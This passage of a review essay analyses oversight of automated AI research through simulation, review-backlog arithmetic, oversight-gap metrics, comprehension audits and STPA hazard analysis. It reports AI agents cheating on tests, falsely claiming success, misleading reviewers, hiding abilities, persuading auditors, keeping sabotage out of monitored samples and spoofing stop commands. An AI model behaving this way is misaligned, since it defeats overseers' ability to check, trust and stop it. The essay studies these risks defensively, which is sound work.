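The main concern is validity, because a model that misunderstands the game can still make plausible choices for the wrong reasons, and each mistake carries over into later rounds. Before interpreting any behaviour, Pham and colleagues checked whether Qwen2.5-7B could follow the game. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a round changes the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model that was not among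 the seven, so Claude Opus 5 might do much better, but nobody can tell from its choices alone.

*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (Ghiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) is a more elaborate simulation in which language models play their own developers. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. Each turn lasts a year, and each company can take two actions from a list of seven, which includes buying computing power and lobbying its government but not doing research. Panels of language models check the proposals and score the results. Ghiberdic and Zoe L ran dozens of three-year games but did no statistical analysis, and they call the project a proof of concept. When they gave resources more weight in the score, the companies acquired more resources, so the behaviour partly reflects the scoring.

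### The missing model of an automated laboratory

No published agent-based model appears to simulate AI researchers building their own successors inside a laboratory, though existing simulations cover parts of this process.

Some agent-based simulations model a research community. In *Scientific Liquidity Agents* (2026), 18 simulated researchers registered 274 papers without one successful replication, so checking was the bottleneck. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), researchers who run out of money may leave, which means fewer reviewers the following year. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) gives reviewers individual preferences, so how well a paper does depends partly on who reviews it. None of these simulations includes researchers building better researchers.

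Others simulate generations of AI models but leave out the laboratory. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gives each model a set of beliefs and scores each belief on how well it does on an alignment test and how much good or harm it does. Models with better test results have more descendants. When 10% of the available beliefs were deceptive, meaning they did well on the test but caused harm, deceptive beliefs made up an average of 32% of the final population over 50 runs. Eicher gave helpful and deceptive beliefs the same average test score, so testing mostly removed neutral ones. An automated laboratory could have the same problem if it chose its next model with a test that scored deceptive beliefs as highly as helpful ones.

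*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses equations and numerical simulations to study families of AI systems that depend on people to restore them after failures. If people preferentially restore the systems that have helped them, selection can favour helpful behaviour. If people judge that behaviour imperfectly, strong penalties can instead favour systems that merely look compliant. Lo and Zhao cite Harris's 2026 model of how self-designing AI systems evolve, which may resemble an automated laboratory more closely.

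A model of such a laboratory would include AI research agents, human reviewers, managers and at least one rival laboratory. Each research agent would have a skill level and a hidden tendency to introduce harmful changes. In every round, the agents would propose changes and compete for chips to test them, while reviewers with limited time checked some proposals. Once managers approved a training run, the accepted changes would determine the successor's skill, and any harmful ones that reviewers missed would affect its hidden tendency. The successor would then replace the old agents. Managers could tighten or relax review after seeing what a rival had released.

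This model could estimate both the speed of research and how long people need to find and undo a harmful change. People would still have control if they could do this before the change caused serious harm. The table lists the main data the model would need.

| Part of the model | What the modeller needs to know | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Research agents | How often they succeed, and whether they repeat each other's work | Logs of real research tasks, with each agent's contribution |
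| Successors | How much better agents improve the next model | One development cycle repeated with older and newer agents |
| Hidden tendencies | Whether harmful changes affect the next generation | Small models trained with and without planted faults |
| Reviewers | How long they take and what they miss | Review times, and the share of planted faults they find |
| Managers | When they relax or restore review | Dated changes in review policy, set beside rivals' releases |

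Most of these data would have to come from the laboratories. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) says it is unclear how well today's self-improving systems can make frontier AI research more efficient, which is the link from agents to successors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports one group's estimate that human reviewers would need months to review what its agents produced in a few weeks.

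The number of agents is less of a problem. According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. A simulation of that size could give most agents simple rules and use detailed rules only for the few managers whose decisions affect everyone.

### Objections and replies

An agent-based model can have dozens of adjustable numbers, so critics reasonably suspect that its builder could get any result. The three-laboratory example has only six, and changing one phrase in its rule still reversed the outcome. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) replies that such models are valuable for revealing unintended consequences, not for prediction. This is a good defence of claims that something can happen, such as a safety rule making laboratories race faster, but not of claims about how likely it is. To justify a claim about likelihood, the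 modeller would have to vary the rules as well as the numbers and find out which results still hold. The objection also applies to models built from equations. Gan's data determine only the product of κ and π, so Gan has to assume a value for one of them.

Validation is harder, because there is no history of automated laboratories to compare a simulation with. Modellers can still check parts of a simulation. Eicher used a known formula to confirm that the simulation gave the right share of deceptive beliefs before selection began, and Pham and colleagues reproduced the estimates from the human experiment almost exactly. These checks show that the code works, but the assumptions could still be false. Experiments like that of Fernández Domingos and Han can test a decision rule, although people playing online for small sums may behave differently from managers with billions at stake. A stronger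 test would be to predict how a laboratory will change its review after a rival's next release, then compare the prediction with what the laboratory does.

Using language models as stand-ins for people raises further doubts. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) cites studies which found that the models may misrepresent real behaviour, pick up patterns that exist only in the simulation, or amplify biases from their training. Researchers, including Pham and colleagues, usually respond by limiting such simulations to exploration unless they have checked them against the people the models represent.

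The objection is weaker for an automated laboratory, where many of the actors really are language models. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) observes such models directly as they grow hops and barley, trade them to make beer, decide how much to share with people, and revise their own principles after each round. Agents that began as altruists drifted towards selfishness. Principles that restricted trade with selfish partners were meant to prevent this, but alignment eventually collapsed anyway. Beer-making is very different from AI research, and the result might not hold for other models or instructions. But a simulated laboratory could use the same models, tools and prompts as a real one, so it would need stand-ins only for the managers and reviewers, not for the research agents.

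## What happens to human control when research output outgrows review?

Reviewers have a limited number of hours however many agents they supervise, and a modeller can study the effect of that limit without simulating each person. System dynamics is modelling with stocks (quantities that accumulate), the flows that change them, and the feedback between them. In an automated laboratory, AI output is the inflow, human review is the outflow, and unreviewed work is the stock:

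change in unreviewed work = AI output − human review

Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 150 code changes a week and its staff review 100, so the backlog grows by 50 a week. After ten weeks it reaches 500, and a new change has to wait five weeks for review. If the laboratory then hires enough people to review 150 a week, the backlog stops growing but doesn't shrink, so a new change still waits more than three weeks. To clear the backlog, staff would have to review changes faster than the agents produce them for a while, and the agents may be getting faster too.

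If a person must approve every change before it enters the codebase, the backlog only slows research down, and it would appear in Burtsev's model as a longer delay. If the agents' changes take effect at once, the backlog consists of unchecked changes that may already be shaping the next model. A company in a hurry can move from holding changes back to letting them through, for example by exempting small ones from review, without ever deciding to weaken a safeguard.

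### How much oversight does the research need?

The size of a backlog says little about its importance. A thousand changes to the layout of a dashboard may need less checking than one change to the test that decides whether a model is safe. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, therefore start from what oversight is for. On their definition, people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for instance by checking the agents' work for errors. They use three quantities:

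- oversight demand, which is how much oversight the research needs;
- oversight capacity, which is the ability to provide it and includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools;
- achieved oversight, which is how much the research actually gets.

The oversight gap is the demand for oversight minus the oversight achieved. It is measured with achieved oversight rather than capacity because a company can have good reviewers and still not use them, whether to save money or through negligence. If reviewers started to skim, the backlog would shrink, but the gap would stay as wide or grow.

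Chan and colleagues don't specify how much oversight is enough, because people disagree about how much speed and money to give up for it. They look only at changes in the demand for oversight, which makes the concept easier to use. But a company using it could know that its gap was widening without knowing when to stop.

Automation can narrow the gap between research output and review. If agents write the code, researchers have more time to check it, although they may spend that time making models more capable. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. Agents may also come to make fewer mistakes than people. Chan and colleagues compare this automation to the move from assembly language, in which programmers spelled out each machine instruction, to higher-level languages. Developers no longer saw those details, but they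 could build much more complex software that still behaved roughly as they intended.

Automation can also widen the gap. Agents produce more work per hour, and they may use methods that people find hard to follow. If progress speeds up, a single decision to train the next model could lead to a larger jump in capability than it would today. A company that needs fewer researchers also has fewer people to check the work, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from writing the code themselves.

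*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is mainly concerned with the loss of knowledge. It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at debugging, with no significant gain in efficiency on average. In stock-and-flow terms, a larger inflow of agents' work can reduce the outflow of reviewed work, because people who spend their days approving that work gradually become worse at judging it.

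Mitchell and colleagues also describe a reinforcing loop that runs through training. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it is fluent and confident. If the company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, the next model writes plans that are even easier to approve, and reviewers look at them less closely. This can happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and have no measurements of its strength inside an AI laboratory.

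### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Six mostly track how far automation has gone and how fast AI is improving: AI's results on research tasks, comparisons of those results with people's, gains in computing efficiency, staff surveys, how computing power is used, and its share of research spending. The other eight bear more directly on oversight.

| What a company would record | What it indicates |
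|---|---|
| How often its oversight catches an AI that testers have told to sabotage research | Capacity |
| Number, seniority and performance of its researchers | Capacity and achieved oversight |
| How researchers spend their time, including on oversight | Achieved oversight |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and how closely people check it | Demand and achieved oversight |
| Results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Demand |
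| Real incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Demand |
| Actions that AI may take with and without human approval | Demand |
| Defects in AI-generated work, grouped by how much oversight the work received | The gap itself |

The last metric is the only one that measures the gap directly, and Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort. A company would have to label its AI-generated work, record who checked it, and later trace defects back to it. The results would come late and would miss any defect that nobody finds. Lists of permitted actions and surveys about high-stakes decisions are much easier to start with. The metrics are more useful together, since a rise in AI's role in important decisions would be more worrying if defects were rising too.

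### How far output has outgrown review

Pistillo and colleagues combine figures from Anthropic's own reports. The company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) as potentially harmful each week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies agents produce 50 to 100 million a week on the company's most-used internal platform and people read at most about one in a million. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions went to people for review.

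These percentages may overstate the problem. Software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts before anyone reads them, so the 50 should be among the most worrying. The figures also cover only dedicated safety review, so they leave out researchers who read their own agents' work. Still, reviewers have little spare capacity. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed a person's attention, reviewing them at 50 a week would take 100 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues accept that people could work faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe one. Safety engineers class a stop order that arrives after the damage as an unsafe control action.

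Lermen (2026) estimates in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth of that. If the number of agents grows in line with the world's computing power, the ratio of output to reading would reach about a million to one within four years, and any summary people read would have to leave out more and more.

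Lermen's writing speed seems too high for real research. Pistillo and colleagues report that the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI ran on one mathematical problem generated 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. If the 88 hours are clock time, each agent averaged about 41 tokens a second. Even at that rate, the agents wrote roughly 300 times as much as a thousand full-time readers could have read. But nobody had to read it all, because a computer could verify the result. When a machine can check the answer, the volume of text overstates how much oversight is needed, but most decisions about whether a model is safe don't have an answer that a machine can check.

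Ordinary software companies offer better evidence about how people respond when output rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose management had told them to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before. If these figures cover the same period, the number of pull requests per developer that no person reviewed rose about fivefold.

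So the company kept up by letting work bypass its human reviewers, not because they got faster. The code didn't obviously get worse. The number of changes that undid earlier ones rose 1.4-fold, less than output did, but people undo only the mistakes they notice. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval, though they didn't go through more rounds of review.

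Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that pull requests had become larger and more numerous and that their authors took less care with them, which led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. They found AI review helpful for speed and quality, but those who had adopted it did not report less difficulty in keeping up. This might only mean that the most overloaded teams adopted it first.

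None of these developers were building frontier AI models. A laboratory that builds them has stronger reasons to be careful, but it also has faster agents. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code grew while human review comments per line declined. They conclude that the volume of AI's work could overwhelm oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

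### How flaws could pass to the next model

A missed flaw matters more in AI research than in most software because it can affect the system that does the next round of research. For example, an agent might accidentally propose a faulty measure of honesty, and later agents would then train models to score well on it. Bodkin and colleagues note that once a flaw has influenced a trained model, removing it may require retraining the model, and people may be unable to detect it at all.

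An AI system that does research could also cause a loss of control on purpose, and Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) sets out ways this could happen. The map's premises are that the system works on AI research, is highly capable, and is already misaligned and inclined to scheme, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Such a system could influence its successor's training or interfere with the successor's safety tests, and so set off the misalignment cycle that Pistillo and colleagues fear.

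The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The map describes what a scheming system could do, not how likely one is, so it gives a reader who doubts that today's models scheme no reason for alarm by itself. Apollo Research defends the premise by pointing out that a scheming system hides its intentions, so a company could deploy one without knowing. Pistillo and colleagues offer some evidence for this, citing an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model and standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from the company's production models. The experiment shows that tests can miss misalignment, but not that misalignment would arise by itself or that a successor would inherit it. Neither Apollo publication estimates how often inheritance would occur.

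### When flaws start to spread

A made-up example can join the growth of output to the inheritance of flaws. Suppose each flaw that gets past review leads to 1.3 similar flaws in the next generation of models. People review half of the agents' output and catch 80% of the flaws in what they read. The number of flaws changes from one generation to the next by a factor of:

1.3 × (1 − coverage × 0.8)

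With 50% coverage, reviewers catch 40% of all flaws and the multiplier is 0.78, so inherited flaws gradually die out. Over the next year, output grows eightfold and review capacity grows by half.

| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 800 |
| Work that people can review | 50 | 75 |
| Coverage | 50% | 9.4% |
| Share of flaws caught | 40% | 7.5% |
| Multiplier per generation | 0.78 | 1.20 |
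| What 100 flaws become after five generations | 29 | 251 |

Flaws that were dying out start to spread when coverage drops below about 29%, because the multiplier then passes one. This happens even though the reviewers are as careful as before and the laboratory has expanded their capacity. If output and capacity each grow at a steady rate, coverage falls below this threshold after roughly four months. As with the threshold in Burtsev's model, people could easily miss the crossing.

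Growth models could supply two of the inputs, the increase in output and the length of a generation. With a multiplier of 1.2, the number of flaws doubles in a little under four generations. That is nearly two years if a generation takes six months, but less than four months if it takes one month. Faster research therefore lowers review coverage and leaves less time to notice that flaws are accumulating.

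Keeping the multiplier below one would not be enough for safety. If agents introduce ten new flaws in each generation and the multiplier stays at 0.78, the total settles at about 45. If eight times as much output brings eight times as many new flaws, the total settles at about 360, even if the laboratory hires enough people to keep coverage at 50%.

The most doubtful number is the 1.3, which isn't based on data. If each surviving flaw produced fewer than one copy on average, inherited flaws would die out even without review. The example also assumes that people choose what to read at random. If monitors directed them so well that the 9% they read contained half of all the flaws, they would catch 40% of the flaws and the multiplier would return to 0.78. So the figure of 50 transcripts a week at Anthropic isn't enough to tell whether its review works. That depends heavily on whether the monitors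 choose the right 50, and a scheming agent would try to keep its sabotage out of them.

The 80% catch rate may also be too high. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and the people they advised chose it 86% of the time. Some would probably have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence doesn't account for the full 86%.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that laboratories plant flaws throughout the agents' work and count how many escape both the monitors and the human reviewers. In the example, 60% would escape at the start and 92.5% a year later. American airport security already does something similar by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who act on the monitors'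 flags. Such tests probably overstate how many flaws reviewers catch, since reviewers behave differently if they suspect a test. Mitchell and colleagues would also use missed flaws as a signal that a reviewer needs a break or retraining.

Pistillo and colleagues would also measure the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. A sudden increase in these times would be a sign that reviewers were overloaded. Modellers could also use the measurements to compare human response time with the speed of research.

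### Can AI reviewers close the gap?

One could argue that human coverage no longer matters much, because AI can read everything that people can't. Suppose an AI reviewer in the example reads all of the output and catches 60% of the flaws, while people still review 9%. If the AI and the people miss flaws independently, the multiplier drops from 1.2 to 0.48. After five generations, a hundred flaws would fall to about three.

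But the AI reviewer might always miss the same 40% of flaws, because it shares a blind spot with the agents that made them. The first generation looks equally good, with 100 flaws falling to 48, so anyone who judged the reviewer by its first results would trust it. The remaining flaws, however, are all of the type it can't see. If copies of these flaws are also of that type, the reviewer catches nothing from then on, and the number grows by 20% per generation until it is back at 100 after the fifth.

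In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that shared blind spots are likely even if no AI system is scheming. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents does most of the research needed to judge whether its successor is safe. Some of this work has clear criteria, such as whether the code for an experiment runs. But there are no clear criteria for the decisive judgements, which are whether good behaviour in a test means good behaviour in real use and how much confidence all the evidence together justifies. They argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on questions like these, so an agent can't tell from human approval whether its answer was right.

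They expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot than people's, for several reasons. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that would not occur to a human researcher. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a filename that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Later, the arguments for a model's safety may become too complex for people to follow.

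Most importantly, agreement between studies by copies of one model can be weak evidence, because the copies share weights and training data and their studies may rest on the same false assumption. If ten safety tests would each miss a dangerous model half the time, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If there is a 5% chance that the tests share a false assumption that makes them all useless, the chance that all ten miss it is at least one in twenty. Ten favourable results could then give people far more confidence than they should have, even if every test was carried out correctly.

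Most sciences correct such mistakes over time because later experiments contradict them. Bowkis and colleagues think AI safety can't rely on this, since the contradiction might come only after a company has deployed a misaligned system. They cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks as a sign that agents already misreport their work. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many current errors are easy to catch, and their claim that this will change is a forecast.

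The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment on automated safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems, including deception, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on small models and sharing the results. A method counted only if the model did not get significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

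For all ten problems, the agents' best method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents because the researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

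In another part of the experiment, closer to the feedback loop, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the model trained on this data scored 65% on an alignment test covering the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests a weaker model can do useful safety work on a stronger one. It doesn't show that the stronger model was safe in general, because Chen and colleagues measured only the ten problems Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

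Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. No confirmed case became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so the count leaves out any cheating it couldn't recognise. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

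The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues and limit their own claim to problems that existing benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the judgements that such measurements leave open. AI reviewers could therefore deal with a large share of ordinary flaws, giving people more time for questions that no benchmark answers. This would narrow the gap only if companies used the time that way. At the company with the 802 developers, AI review partly replaced human review instead of adding to it.

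AI monitoring can also fail simply because it isn't running. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI monitors its models in most settings but not all, and that some of its agents have started deployments with monitoring switched off.

### Making progress wait for understanding

If people can't review everything and AI can't fully replace them, a laboratory could limit its output to what its staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose to enforce this with comprehension audits, which resemble the oral examination for a doctorate. Independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand its design, how it behaves and how they produced it, and know the main findings well. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it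 does if nobody in the field can.

Someone on the team must understand each key part, though no single person has to understand them all. If the team fails to meet this requirement, it stops developing that piece of work, and the company holds back any release that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues criticise the metrics of Chan and colleagues for lacking this kind of trigger.

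In a stock-and-flow model, the audits would add a balancing loop in which more teams fail their audits when output outruns understanding, and output slows until people catch up. The auditors need to check only a sample. If one in ten pieces of a laboratory's research has nobody who understands it, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one such piece. The audits are much less likely to catch a single act of sabotage. If it affects one piece of research in a thousand, 20 random audits have a 2% chance of selecting that piece, and the team might explain it well without knowing about the flaw.

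## How does a hazard analysis represent loss of control?

Sabotage could reach the next model even if a team passed its comprehension audit and its reviewers followed every rule. STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents, covers cases like this, in which nothing has broken down. Under STAMP, accidents happen because people or machines fail to enforce a safety constraint, a limit that a system must stay within, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft. Safety engineers apply STAMP through a hazard analysis method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in a handbook.

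### Accidents without a broken part

One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software had both worked as designed, and the accident came from their interaction.

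Fault tree analysis, an older method, explains accidents through component failures. The analyst writes the accident at the top of a diagram, adds the failures that could lead to it, and combines their probabilities. Suppose a dangerous training run continues if a monitor misses it, a manager ignores the alert or the stop command fails. If each failure has a 1% chance and they are independent, the chance that the run continues is about 3%. A separate automatic cut-off that fails one time in ten would reduce this to about 0.3%.

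Such numbers are reliable only if failures occur at random and the analyst knows how they depend on each other. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people don't fail at random. They also describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, and the malfunction also cut power to the system that should have removed the smoke. An analyst who thinks of shared causes like this can add them to a fault tree. But the 3% would still leave out every run that continues even though the monitor, the manager and the stop command all work, perhaps because the monitor checks for the wrong thing.

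Fault trees have the advantage of producing probabilities. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses a fault tree to map how recursive self-improvement could end in disaster, and includes the people who manage the research as well as the AI. The diagram is meant as a foundation for calculating the risk, but nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate the probabilities.

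Leveson and Thomas say that, in comparisons, STPA has found every accident scenario that the older methods found, and many more. They helped develop STPA, so this claim needs independent support.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

In a simple example, an AI agent trains a new model and adjusts the data and settings during the run. A research manager can pause the run or stop it permanently.

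The first step of STPA is to list the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that would cause a loss if conditions outside the system were at their worst. At a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard, because engineers can control whether the plant releases it but can't control the wind. In the manager's case, one loss is serious harm to people outside the company, and one hazard is that the training run continues outside the limits people approved.

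Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint that the run must stay within its approved limits. Leveson and Thomas recommend a further constraint in case the first one fails. If the run leaves its limits, people must notice and stop it before serious harm follows. Breaking this second constraint is close to what Carlucci and colleagues define as loss of control, and their definition also includes the time limit.

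In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs what. The manager is at the top, the agent in the middle and the training run at the bottom. Commands such as "pause" and "stop" go down, and feedback such as test results and alerts goes up. Every controller, whether a person or a machine, has a way of making decisions and a process model, which is its representation of the process it controls.

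An arrow for a command shows only that someone can send it, not that it will arrive or that the receiver will obey it. The diagram can still expose a problem immediately. For example, alerts might go to an engineer on night duty who has no authority to stop the run, while the manager who can stop it gets only a daily summary.

### When a command becomes unsafe

The third step is to find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in particular circumstances. STPA defines four types, and the analyst checks each command against all of them.

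| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The manager does not stop the run while it is using data that nobody approved |
| Given wrongly | The manager stops the run while it is restoring an earlier, approved version of the model, so the faulty version stays in use |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The manager stops the run after it has already copied a faulty model to other systems |
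| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The manager lifts a pause before staff have found the fault, or keeps it in place so long that staff move the work to a system with fewer checks |

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration, such as a pause. An order to stop the run permanently has no duration, so it can't last too long, though it can still come too late.

Leveson and Thomas say these four types are provably complete, but a particular list of unsafe commands may still be incomplete, because the analyst has to think of the circumstances in which a command would be dangerous. Those circumstances must be real conditions, not the manager's beliefs about them. For example, "The manager does not stop the run while it is outside its limits" is a proper entry. The analyst works out why the manager fails to stop it in the fourth step.

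The analyst can turn each unsafe command into a requirement, which for late commands must include a time limit. Suppose an agent that has left its limits would take three hours to cause serious harm. The monitor reports every 20 minutes, the manager needs up to 30 minutes to read an alert and decide, and shutting down the run takes another 10. The whole response takes at most an hour, which leaves two hours to spare. If the next agent works four times as fast, the harm takes only 45 minutes, and the same response could come 15 minutes too late. The analyst can use STPA to identify the need for a time limit, but has to get its value from elsewhere, such as a growth model or measurements of how fast the agents work.

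### Why a careful manager might not stop the run

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about or how a correct command could fail to take effect.

In one scenario, the manager reads a good safety test result at nine in the morning and lets the run continue. At ten, the agent adds new training data, as its instructions allow. By noon the AI behaves differently, but the next test isn't due until the evening, so the manager's screen still shows the morning's result and the manager sees no reason to stop the run. The test was accurate, the screen works and the agent has followed its instructions, but the manager's process model still describes the AI as it was before the agent added the data.

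Machines can have the same problem. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft's automatic brake controller receives a wheel speed that briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The controller then treats the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake, although the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

A controller's process model can be wrong because feedback was false, late, misread or ignored, or because nobody designed the system to provide it. The remedy depends on the cause. A new test after every change of data, with a label showing which version each test covered, might have helped the manager, but reading the screen more carefully would not have.

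In another scenario, the manager does order the run to stop, but the software that manages the company's chips can't distinguish this from a crash, so it restarts the run automatically. If nothing checks whether the run has ended, the manager will wrongly believe that it has. A growth model might treat the manager's order as the end of the run, but STPA also examines what can go wrong after the order is given.

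### An early application to frontier AI

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside the company that developed it. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so it relies on automated monitors, human auditors and a team that can shut down the deployment. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for this arrangement. Mylius wanted to see whether STPA would reveal causes of harm that a less systematic analysis could miss.

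One of the unsafe control actions closely resembles the late stop in the manager's example. The team detects a serious incident but delays the shutdown because the company is rushing to finish important research. It wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough. The security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders, and the people who decide underestimate the possible damage. The monitors work in this scenario, and the harm results from decisions people make afterwards.

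Two other scenarios combine technical and human causes. In one, a bug prevents a command from fully clearing the agent's memory, and no feedback shows that the command failed. In the other, the agent persuades an auditor to approve work that the auditor would otherwise have found highly suspicious. This requires an auditor who can be persuaded and a channel for persuading them, and it becomes easier if the same auditor deals with the agent for a long time. Changing auditors regularly or having a second person check their decisions might solve this problem, but a better monitor would not.

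Mylius concludes that the analysis made several such causes explicit and that addressing them would strengthen the safety case. It is hard to tell how much STPA contributed to this result. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. A fairer test would compare STPA with another method given the same time and information.

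The analysis is also only a demonstration of the method. It follows one of 18 hazards and develops scenarios for four unsafe control actions, which Mylius chose for variety rather than importance. It covers only the period after the company, which is hypothetical, has deployed the agent. Mylius recommends a small trial at a real developer and cites one at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of Google's services. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that the method can work without much staff time, although engineers have a much longer record of reliability problems to learn from than of loss of control.

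### Where the control loop can fail

Mylius started with one arrangement and worked out how it could fail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies causes that could apply to many systems. It considers a simple case in which people control a process that contains an AI system, and sorts the causes by the part of the control loop where the problem arises.

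| Part of the loop | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm (how people decide what to do) | The rules are missing, inadequate, too slow or abandoned too early | Staff know that they should take a system offline, but the company depends on it too much |
| Process model (what people believe about the AI) | People are wrong about its goals, abilities or behaviour | A model hides its abilities in tests, so people choose safeguards for a weaker one |
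| Controlled process (the system that contains the AI) | The AI does not carry out commands | The AI works towards only some of the intended goals and ignores commands about the others |
| Actuators, sensors and delays (how commands and feedback travel) | Commands or feedback arrive late, altered or not at all | The AI manipulates the authentication system so that a genuine command appears to come from an impostor |

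The problem of people abandoning rules too early is especially relevant to a company automating its research. After a year without accidents, a laboratory might conclude that its safeguards were unnecessary and relax them, when it had only been lucky. Barrett and colleagues draw on Leveson's earlier work to describe how control systems often decay like this before anything goes wrong, with weaknesses building up until an event exposes several at once. Regular audits can reveal the decay earlier, and their absence is itself a warning sign.

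Barrett and colleagues test their classification on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read chat messages and flag plans for bomb attacks. The loss is an explosion in a crowded place, and the hazard is an unidentified threat. In one pathway, the agent learns that certain patterns in the data predict attacks better than the search terms its supervisors chose, so it starts using those patterns. A supervisor checks a sample of messages, sees that the agent no longer flags some of the chosen terms, and orders it to go back to them. The agent then detects fewer real threats. The agent has the same goal as its supervisor, and the supervisor is doing the job properly but doesn't know why the agent changed its method.

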